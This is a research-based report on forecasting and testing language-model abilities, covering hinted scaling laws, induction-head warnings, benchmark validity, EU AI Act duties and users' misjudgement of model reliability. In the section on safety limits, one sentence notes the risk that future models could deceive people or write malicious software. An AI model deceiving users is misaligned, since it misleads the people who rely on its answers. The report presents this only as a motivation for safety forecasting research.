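Compute also predicts a model's abilities less well once developers train the model further for particular kinds of task. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), recent studies find that this later training often brings out latent abilities, so models that used similar amounts of compute can differ widely in what they can do. A scaling law fitted only to next-word prediction may therefore fail to predict much of what a finished chatbot can do.

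### Forecasting an ability that small models lack

When every small model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. In 2024 Snell and colleagues tried to make the ability show up early by fine-tuning, which means training a small model further on examples of the task. A model that sees only a few examples in its prompt may need a low loss before it does better than chance. After fine-tuning, less capable models pass that point too, and more examples move it further. They described the shift as

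E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. After estimating k, α and C, they extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues fitted this to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks they tried, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. It did not reach very far ahead, because the models in which the ability appeared had used only 1.9 to 4.3 times as much compute as the ones needed for the forecast. They contrast this with OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which covered a 1,000-fold increase in compute but concerned abilities that the smaller models already showed. They also estimated that Meta's Llama 2 would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters,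 but they couldn't check this because the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion.

Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got much further by making the test easier. They gave a model part of a worked solution, either the opening portion or the whole text with some words blanked out. In another version, they combined its next-word predictions with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution. Small models that score near zero without help score something with a large enough hint, and accuracy rises smoothly with both the size of the hint and the size of the model. A single formula covers both:

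accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of compute or of the number of parameters, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. F is a floor for models that can't do the task at all, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve. Because the formula adds C and H, a bigger hint has the same effect as some amount of extra compute. Setting H to zero and C to the size of a future model gives the forecast for the original test.

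Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the formula to Delphi models that had used at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, then forecast the GSM8K score of the 25-billion-parameter model, which used a thousand times as many. Their forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In one case, the ordinary curve predicted a score close to 100% for a model that scored 12%.

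These are the best published results for this problem that give an error in percentage points, but the method needs a test with worked solutions and is sensitive to random variation between training runs, as the work on random seeds would suggest. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several training runs at almost every size of Delphi. When they used only the original run at each size, the mean error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Their main comparisons leave out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, so they are a weak test of whether the method would wrongly predict an ability that never appears.

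Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also use worked solutions, but they give the model the solution instead of asking it to solve the problem. At each token, they record measures such as how uncertain the model is and whether the next token was among its top guesses. Their reasoning is that a model may recognise the crucial steps before it can find them itself. They learned weights for these measures on four benchmarks, then used the weighted measures to rank 18 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on two others. The average correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. Loss is therefore a poor way to compare the reasoning ability of models from different families.

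A ranking is less useful than a forecast score for deciding whether to rely on a model, because the best of 18 models may still not be good enough. Patel and colleagues also used early checkpoints of a training run to forecast accuracy after up to 18 times as much compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods. They took their worked solutions for the ranking from three strong open models, so some existing system could already attempt the tasks.

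All these methods depend on training small models well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. The predictions were accurate when they tried 256 combinations of training settings at each size, but with four combinations they could see no scaling law. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This may be why earlier researchers considered scaling laws from such small models unreliable.

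However, Lourie, Cho and colleagues forecast loss. To draw conclusions about abilities, they assume that models with the same loss and the same training data have the same abilities, and they accept that these abilities are often impossible to predict. Their method can help a developer choose between two designs with little compute, but it can't predict whether either one will be able to read a contract.

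### Warnings during training

Developers who can't forecast an ability before training starts may still get some warning before it appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction heads, attention heads that let a model continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, an induction head helps the model predict "B". A simpler kind of head, which attends to the previous token, forms before induction heads do.

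Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their seed. Induction appeared a median of 975 training steps after the simpler head, or about 15% of the run. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a 300-step window, and induction appeared within it in all 15 of the others. The rule, fixed in advance, also worked in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. A rule based on falling loss put the runs in the right order equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice.

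Howe then tried to break the rule by training ten models that could not develop induction, using a new artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for a separate reason. The warning appeared in all ten. Waiting for an early sign in the model's behaviour as well eliminated these false alarms. The 975-step delay also depended on the training settings, and more than doubled when Howe halved the learning rate. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the warning typically came 84% of the way through the training that preceded the ability.

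This forecast has faced more demanding tests than most forecasts of emergence, but it covers a single ability in tiny models, and researchers already knew how that ability arises. The false alarms show how heavily the forecast relies on that knowledge. Researchers know of no comparable early sign for most of what people ask models to do.

### Abilities that nobody has named

Average performance over many benchmarks is easier to forecast than performance on a single task. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this claim to Gadre and colleagues, who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks. Forecasts of an average are useful for deciding whether a larger model is worth its cost, but less useful for choosing tasks to give it, because the average can rise while performance on one of its tasks falls.

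Forecasts for single tasks now work under good conditions. These include having several small models trained in the same way and, for the longest forecasts, having worked solutions. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small open models on tasks that larger models could already do. The leading developers may have better unpublished methods, but outsiders can't check them.

None of these methods can forecast an ability that nobody has thought of. Each one starts with a test, a set of examples or a known mechanism, and without one of these, developers have nothing to measure in the small models. With today's methods, OpenAI might have estimated GPT-2's French score before training the model, but only if someone had thought to test French, which the developers had tried to filter out of the training data.

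This limits what forecasting can do for safety. Snell and colleagues were partly motivated by the risk that future models will be able to deceive people or write malicious software. Developers can list such abilities and try to forecast each one, but they will miss any ability not on the list until someone finds it in a finished model. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending hints to safety tests, though they have not tried it.

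Even a good forecast for a named task predicts only average accuracy. A predicted GSM8K score of 26% doesn't identify which problems the model will solve, or show whether it will solve the same ones on a second attempt. An error of 3 points matters little at that level, but it would be serious for the company with the contracts, because a model that gets 96% of the dates right makes four times as many mistakes as one that gets 99% right.

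## Why can a general model not be tested like software built for one purpose?

A company can't learn from forecasts which contract dates a model will get right, so someone has to test the finished model. Engineers' methods for testing software work best when a program has a stated purpose, a specification of correct behaviour, and known operating conditions that a manageable number of tests can cover.

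### Four tests for a leap year

The purpose of a function that checks whether a year is a leap year is to keep a calendar right. Its specification fits in one sentence: a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Its operating conditions are whole numbers within some range. Four tests cover the rule: 2023 (not divisible by 4), 2024 (divisible by 4 but not by 100), 1900 (divisible by 100 but not by 400), and 2000 (divisible by 400).

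Four tests are enough because the tester can read the code. A function that checks these divisions handles 2027 the same way it handles 2023, so a correct answer for one year shows that the function is correct for many others. If the programmer had cheated by listing the four test years in the code, the tester could see that too.

Larger programs, such as payroll systems, are harder to test. Nobody can try every input, specifications have gaps, and some faults get through testing. But when a payroll system pays someone twice, everyone agrees that this is a fault, and an engineer can usually find the lines responsible and work out who else they affected.

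A general model has no single purpose, and users may give it anything they can type or upload. A company can write some of the missing specification for its own task. For the contract dates, it can name the three dates to find, have lawyers define what counts as an effective date, and limit the model to supply agreements in English. A summary is harder to specify because two lawyers may disagree about what a good one contains.

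When a general model answers correctly about one contract, the company that developed it can't tell which other contracts it will also get right. Nobody can work out from the model's parameters which contracts it handles in the same way, and two agreements that look alike to a lawyer may get different answers.

### 200,000 kinds of test

Suppose evaluators tried to cover a general model as thoroughly as those four years cover the leap-year rule. They list 200 tasks, 20 languages, 10 types of document and 5 levels of difficulty, which gives

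200 × 20 × 10 × 5 = 200,000

combinations, or cells, before anyone repeats a test or rewords a prompt. One instance per cell would show very little. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, evaluators need about 300 instances without a mistake. Doing this in every cell takes 60 million instances. The computing might be affordable, but the answer key would not be. If an expert needs five minutes to write each correct answer, the key takes 5 million hours, or about 2,500 people working for a year.

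Some of the cells make no sense, and hardly anyone would use many of the others. But 200 tasks is probably too few. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose new tasks for itself 5,000 times. Of these, 1,330 passed a filter for being interestingly different from earlier ones, although a model applied the filter, so some may be minor variations. About a fifth of the proposals were still passing at the end, with no sign that new tasks were running out. With 1,330 tasks, the grid would have 1.33 million cells.

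Evaluators therefore have to test a sample and generalise. A random sample from the whole grid gives a good estimate of the average. With 2,000 instances and a true success rate of 90%, the estimate will usually be within 1.3 percentage points of the true rate. But suppose the model always fails on invoices in Finnish, which make up one cell in 200. This lowers the average by only about half a point. Around ten of the 2,000 instances would be Finnish invoices, and evaluators could easily miss what those ten failures had in common among the roughly 200 failures in the sample.

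Evaluators can learn more from a sample by assuming that each task, language, document type and level has a fixed effect on the success rate, whatever it is combined with. They then have only 235 effects to estimate, and can predict the results for combinations they have never tested. For Finnish invoices, they would combine the effect of Finnish with the effect of invoices. The prediction will be wrong if the model can handle other Finnish documents and invoices in other languages, but not Finnish invoices.

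In pairwise testing, software testers similarly assume that most faults involve only one or two settings, so they try every pair of settings at least once. This grid has 4,000 pairs of a task and a language, so pairwise testing would take at least 4,000 tests. That is manageable, but one test per pair is convincing only if the software does the same thing each time and treats similar inputs alike.

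### What benchmarks leave out

Hundreds of public benchmarks already exist, each testing a sample of the tasks a general model might be given. Most tasks remain untested because benchmark designers can test only what they think of. Lu and colleagues point out that users often run into failures that no benchmark covers.

A second concern is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. The 29 specialists who reviewed these papers found a weakness in at least one area in nearly every one.

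| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defining what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Giving evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Choosing at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
| Using complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The low figure for random selection matters most to someone who wants to generalise from benchmark scores. About one benchmark in eight used only material that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can solve problems with larger numbers.

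These percentages are somewhat rough. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without a conference paper, and everything after 2024. But the gap between current practice and what generalising requires is too large for reviewer disagreement to explain.

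Many benchmarks also combine several abilities in one score. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% measured something made up of several parts. GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, tests reading, logic and arithmetic together. Suppose two models both score 80%, but one misreads long questions and the other makes mistakes in multiplication. A shop that wants to check short orders with large numbers should choose the first, but it can't tell that from the scores. The answer format can also affect the score. About a fifth of the benchmarks required structured output, such as code-like lists of fields, so a model may lose marks for a misplaced bracket even when its answer is right.

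In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) examined the demands of individual benchmark questions. They found that many benchmarks required abilities other than the one their designers named, or covered too narrow a range of difficulty. They add that an average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on the AIME, is little help in predicting whether a model will answer a particular question correctly.

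Psychologists faced a similar problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and since the 1950s they have had two checks. Scores on different tests of the same trait should agree, and they should agree less with scores on tests of other traits. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies these checks to the abilities of AI models. A contract benchmark would fail the second check if models' scores on it followed their mathematics scores as closely as their scores on other contract benchmarks. It might then mostly be measuring how strong each model is overall. The second check is probably harder to pass, because stronger models tend to do better at almost everything.

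Benchmarks also become saturated, which means the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. Small differences between high scores matter to someone who cares about reliability, but errors in the answer key can hide them. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 98%, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model is right 98% or 99.5% of the time.

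The questions may also have leaked into the training data (contamination). A model can then do well by remembering answers instead of working them out, which is harder for an outsider to spot than a list of four test years in a program. According to Bean and colleagues, models' scores fell significantly on a new set of questions similar to those in GSM8K, which suggests that contamination had raised the original scores. Training on closely related material can raise scores even if developers don't copy the test itself, and when a whole field spends years improving its results on one benchmark, researchers keep the methods that suit that benchmark.

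Benchmark designers can reduce the chance that a model has trained on the test questions by keeping some questions secret, generating new ones by program, or putting a unique marker in the files so that developers can filter them out of training data. But when questions are secret, users have to trust someone else's description of what the test contains.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they object to treating a score on it as a measure of general logical reasoning. Using that score to decide whether a model can read contracts would be much harder to justify.

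### Who has to test?

The European Union's AI Act assigns responsibility for some of the testing. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on it, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applications. In the Act's terms, a provider develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses a system in its work.

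A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. A software tester starts from much the same information. The rules are strictest for systems with high-risk purposes, which, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), include employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing. Before selling such a system, the provider must set measures and thresholds that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them.

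The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Providers must write technical documentation, including a version for companies that build the model into their own products (EU-OSHA, 2024). Providers of models that may present systemic risks must also evaluate them and report incidents (European Commission, *General FAQ*). These evaluations concern harms large enough to affect the whole European market. The Act doesn't require providers to measure how often a model fails at an ordinary task, such as reading an expiry date.

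The EU AI Act's lighter duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Its high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before they would have applied. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay does not extend to general-purpose models. As of December 2026, the Act therefore requires documentation for a general model, but its testing duties for high-risk purposes do not yet apply.

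### When a chatbot starts to rank job applicants

A chatbot sold for almost any use doesn't fit neatly into either set of rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify it by how the provider presents it. If the provider describes a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted it. The provider would have to exclude recruitment, for example, in all its materials or meet the high-risk requirements for it.

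The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

Responsibility can also move to the user. A provider may have properly excluded recruitment, but a company sets the chatbot to rank job applicants anyway. Under the current text of the law (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*), the company has changed the intended purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all the duties of one, including testing. The original provider is no longer responsible for that system.

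The Omnibus specified that the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also made breaches of this duty subject to fines. But the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Given the draft guidelines as well, the duty seems to do little for the company with the job applicants. If the chatbot's provider hasn't excluded recruitment, the chatbot may already count as high-risk, and if the provider has excluded it, the provider doesn't have to help.

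A company that builds its own recruitment tool on someone else's model is in a better position, because the model's supplier must agree with it in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. Breaching this duty is also punishable by fines, but like the rest of Article 25, the duty doesn't apply until the high-risk rules do.

A different test applies to companies that change the model itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute, above which the company doing the further training becomes the provider of a new model. Few customers will come near that threshold. Compute is also only a rough guide to whether old test results still hold, because a little fine-tuning can change what a model can do.

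### What developers can't foresee and deployers can't inspect

Developers argue that they can't test for uses they don't know about. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* notes that the idea of an intended purpose comes from product safety law and fits ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot poorly because they have no specific purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) finds that purposes and risk classes are harder to identify for general-purpose systems and agents. A developer also lacks its customers' documents and doesn't know how serious a mistake would be for each of them. To test every possible use before release, it would have to test all 200,000 cells.

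This argument is strong for uses that nobody expected, but weak for uses that the developer advertises. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers of general-purpose systems mention recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions in their marketing, and warns that the draft guidelines "may set a high bar" for them. A company that advertises a use has already foreseen it, so it can presumably test for it.

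Deployers reply that they can't inspect what they are using. They can't search the training data for leaked benchmark questions, so they don't know how far to trust published scores. They usually can't see which failures the developer already knows about. The provider may also change the model behind a service after deployers have tested it.

Access to a model's parameters would not solve most of this, because even its makers have only a limited understanding of when it fails. A list of known failures and a stable version to test would be more useful, and the new Article 25 goes some way towards requiring both in high-risk cases. Deployers also have evidence that developers lack, namely their own documents and people who know the right answers.

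*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) examines how to divide duties among model providers, companies that fine-tune or integrate models, and deployers, using principles that include control and foreseeability. On these principles, developers would sensibly test the uses they advertise, check for contamination and disclose known failures, since they control the training. Deployers would test their own use, which they can foresee best.

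Testing one use also takes far less work than testing a general model. The company with the contracts has one task, one type of document, perhaps two languages and five levels of difficulty, which makes 10 cells instead of 200,000. At 300 instances per cell, it needs 3,000 contracts with checked answers. A large law firm could manage that, but a small business probably couldn't, and even CUAD has only 510 contracts. Reading dates from supply agreements is also unlikely to count as a high-risk use, so the Act probably won't require anyone to test the model for this job, even after 2027. The company would then have to decide for itself how much testing to do, based on how serious the model's mistakes would be.

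## Does success on a hard task mean success on an easier one?

A teacher who sees a student solve a difficult calculus problem doesn't usually check whether she can add, because people learn arithmetic years before calculus and use it in most calculus problems. If a model's success on hard tasks were equally good evidence that it could do easier ones, the company with the contracts could test it on the fifty hardest and assume it would get the dates right in all the others.

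There is less reason to expect a model that succeeds on a hard task to succeed on an easier one than there is with a person. Its training text mixes arithmetic with calculus, and training favours better predictions on either, so it need not learn the easier one first. Models do often learn easier problems first. GPT-3, for example, was perfect on two-digit sums but poor at five-digit ones. But what people find easy also depends on how they see and read. Unscrambling a three-letter word is easy for someone who can see the letters, while most language models receive text as tokens, which often contain several letters.

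### Thirty-two models and no safe region

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether success on a hard task means success on an easier one. They used 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ending with GPT-4, ten from Meta's LLaMA family, and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the results are now of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

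| Task | Instances | What makes an instance harder |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | More carrying |
| Unscrambling a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | More letters |
| Naming the largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | A less well-known starting city |
| Answering science questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | People's own ratings |
| Transforming information, such as shortening an agenda | 730 | Longer text and bigger changes |

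Zhou and colleagues surveyed people about how hard the problems looked, and used the responses to score each problem's difficulty as the percentage of people expected to fail it. They gave each problem to the models in 15 natural wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers.

How hard humans found an instance was a good predictor of the models' errors. Accuracy fell clearly as difficulty rose on nearly every combination of task and model family. But the models made mistakes even at low difficulty. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest instances of any task, after adjusting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard instances.

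These two findings are compatible. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems right, 50% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones. Difficulty predicts its success very well, but a user who gives it only easy problems still gets a wrong answer one time in ten. To rely on the model, the user needs a difficulty level below which it hardly ever fails, and a strong correlation between difficulty and success doesn't guarantee that such a level exists.

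But some of the "easy" instances were not very easy. Zhou and colleagues give three examples of the city task, including one about Toronto, and people expected more than 90% of the population to fail at each. A model that fails at the easier end of this task is therefore not failing at something trivial. Anagrams, which go down to three letters, and sums such as 3913 plus 92 are better evidence that models fail at easy tasks. Zhou and colleagues use that sum to illustrate how a model that can add 50-digit numbers may still get an easier one wrong.

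The results mostly show that larger models did not clearly improve on simpler questions, although Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who commented on the work for Science Media Centre Spain, took the paper's title to mean that they become less reliable on them. The number of wrong answers did rise, because newer models stopped avoiding questions they couldn't answer. Suppose an early model gets 30 questions in 100 right, gives no usable answer to 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The successor is more accurate, but its user has twice as many errors to catch. In a second survey, people checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones. They caught enough of the errors for the combination of model and checker to be fairly safe only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams.

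### When the hard problem contains the easy one

In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built 732 pairs of questions in which solving the hard question takes everything the easy one does and something more. In one pair, the easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows, and asks for the number of windows. Pairs like this avoid two objections a sceptic could raise about anagrams, that a three-letter one and a 20-letter one are different problems and that an average opinion about which is easier proves little.

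They measured how often a model gets the easy question right, given that it got the hard one right:

consistency = Σ P(easyᵢ) × P(hardᵢ) / Σ P(hardᵢ)

where P is the model's probability of answering a question correctly on one attempt, and the sums run over all the pairs. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an average of 92.2% over mathematics, programming and following instructions. So even when it could solve the hard question, it missed the easy one about one time in 13. Yang and colleagues traced some of these failures to misread questions and distracting details.

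How much success on a hard question tells a user about an easier one depends heavily on how good the model already is. On the mathematics pairs, GPT-4 Turbo got 96.2% of the easy questions right overall and 96.8% when it had solved the hard version, so knowing about that success added almost nothing. For the much weaker Llama 2 13B, accuracy on the easy questions was 48.6% overall and 67.2% when it had solved the hard version. Solving a hard problem is therefore evidence that a model can solve an easier one, but with a strong model it does little to rule out the few remaining errors.

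### Newer models

Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, and acknowledged that these might behave differently. For example, a model that can run a short program should have no trouble with addition. In an online supplement, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of failures by four models they had not been able to cover, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. These anecdotes show that the problem persisted, but not how common it was.

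*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gives better figures. It compares a model's accuracy on simple instructions with the share of instructions it follows in all of ten slightly different versions. On instructions about the number of words in the answer, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on the first measure and 88.0% on the second. So although GPT-5 could do far harder things than count words, it failed at least one version of about one in eight of these instructions. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

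In 2026, tasks that are easier for people are still not always easier for models. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, handled parts on a simulated conveyor more reliably than it handled dishes, though most people would find the dishes easier. On a benchmark called Humanity's First Exam, human and model accuracy are even negatively correlated.

### What people infer from one answer

Whether a mismatch does harm depends on what users expect. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these expectations with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements.

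For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A correct answer about a television comedy would probably not affect their view of the model's arithmetic. When the questions seemed related, people revised their estimates, and a wrong answer was more likely to change their minds than a right one. This makes sense if the model is like a person, because missing an easy question is stronger evidence about ability than getting one right.

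The same reasoning misled people about Llama 2 70B. The model correctly tracked which positions several footballers ended up in after a series of swaps, and those who saw this became more confident that it would solve another problem with the same players and slightly different positions, but it got that problem wrong. It also worked out a quantity in economics and then failed at basic arithmetic.

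According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux found in experiments that people judge what a model can do by what humans find difficult. The paper's review of the evidence also reports that people are fairly good at predicting how well a person will do on one task from how they did on another, but poor at making the same prediction for a language model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Someone who sees a model write a good legal memo may therefore trust the dates in it too.

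*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a public quiz in which players read 28 questions, from the capital of France to a chess position, and state the probability that the launch version of GPT-4 would answer each correctly. Players are scored by log-loss, which is calculated like a model's training loss but uses the probability the player gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.69.

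On 26 of the 28 questions, the average player had a loss above 0.69, the loss of someone who never moved the slider. The exceptions were the capital of France and an integration problem. The mean loss across all questions in Carlini's results is about 1.40, twice that baseline. Players did worse on the question about the best move in tic-tac-toe (2.22) than on the one about the best move in chess (1.39), perhaps because they assumed a children's game would be easy for GPT-4.

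Players may still have been right at least as often as a coin flip, because log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A player who gives 0.1% to something that happens loses 6.9 points, ten times the loss from answering 50%. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) describes people as slightly better than chance at the quiz, which may be right if they usually favored the correct answer but were far too confident. Carlini wanted questions that reveal surprising strengths and weaknesses, so the quiz is probably harder than predicting how a model will do on ordinary work.

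### How a better model can lead to worse decisions

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how overconfidence can cancel out an improvement in a model. One model can do only arithmetic. A stronger model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The stronger model is at least as good as the first on every question.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. She has tried the weaker model, so she uses it only for arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. The stronger model solves a few advanced calculus problems, so she assumes it can do all of mathematics and gives it all 300 questions. She gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and her accuracy falls from 100% to 67%.

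Whether she is worse off depends on how bad a mistake is. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −c, the stronger model gives her 200 − 100c and the weaker one gives her 100, so she gains from the stronger model if c is below 1 and loses if it is above. For brainstorming, she should probably take the stronger model and ignore its failures. She should not use it for drug doses unless she can restrict it to the questions it gets right.

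Vafa and colleagues tested whether this was happening with real models. They trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict how people in the survey had revised their estimates, and compared these simulated beliefs with what eight models got right. Their score is higher when confidence is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Wrong answers count for more when users would need more confidence before relying on the model.

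| Model | Score if users require 50% confidence | Score if users require 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models when mistakes counted little and the worst when they counted heavily, but the gap in the last column is tiny. At 99%, each wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. The figures imply that people would have given a little over 60% confidence to wrong answers from both Alpaca and GPT-4. The comparison also rests on only 500 sampled pairs and simulated beliefs, so the difference between the two models could be due to chance. The results do support the claim that people would trust GPT-4's wrong answers about as much as those of a far weaker model.

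A model whose failures are easier to predict can therefore be the better choice. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare two self-driving cars. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other is better on average but fails unpredictably. They consider the first car safer because the driver knows when to take over.

### Consultants at the jagged frontier

A field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group gives more direct evidence that access to a model can make people's work worse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) describe the boundary between what AI can and can't do as jagged, because two tasks that seem equally difficult to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. They randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to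 writing prompts.

Some of the consultants did 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle, all about developing and marketing a new shoe. Compared with the control group, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

The others had to advise a company which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed this case so that the figures alone were misleading and the interviews held the missing details. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70% of those with GPT-4. On average, access to GPT-4 lowered the chance of a correct answer by 19 percentage points.

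The consultants could have ignored GPT-4 and done what their colleagues in the control group did, so the loss came from how they used it. This harm can happen, but one case chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong isn't enough to estimate how often it happens in ordinary consulting. Each consultant also did either the shoe tasks or the investment case, so the experiment doesn't show that success with the shoe tasks led anyone to trust GPT-4 with the investment case.

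The study appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026, when GPT-4 was three years old (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026). The size of the gains and the position of the frontier are specific to GPT-4, and a current model may well combine the spreadsheet with the interviews correctly. The consultants' behaviour may also have changed, since generative AI had been publicly available for less than a year when they took part. The more durable result is that skilled people, working in their own field, did not reliably notice when the model was wrong. Any model that still has a frontier could cause the same kind of loss, though on different tasks.

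### A different order, or random slips?

A model that solves a hard problem and misses an easy one may have its own order of difficulty, in which the "easy" problem is hard. Or it may simply slip now and then, on easy and hard problems alike. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 plain contracts right on a typical run. Running the test three times would help to tell the explanations apart:

| | The same 10 contracts always fail | Every contract fails one time in ten |
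|---|---|---|
| Contracts right on all three runs | 90 | about 73 |
| Contracts wrong on all three runs | 10 | almost none |
| Errors left after taking the majority answer | 10 | at most about 3 |

Random slips alone can produce many of the cases where a model solves a hard question but misses an easier one. If a model independently misses 5% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, this will happen in 4.5% of pairs, even though the model is more reliable on easy questions. Yang and colleagues treat every answer as a random draw in this way, and their results for the strongest models fit this assumption fairly well.

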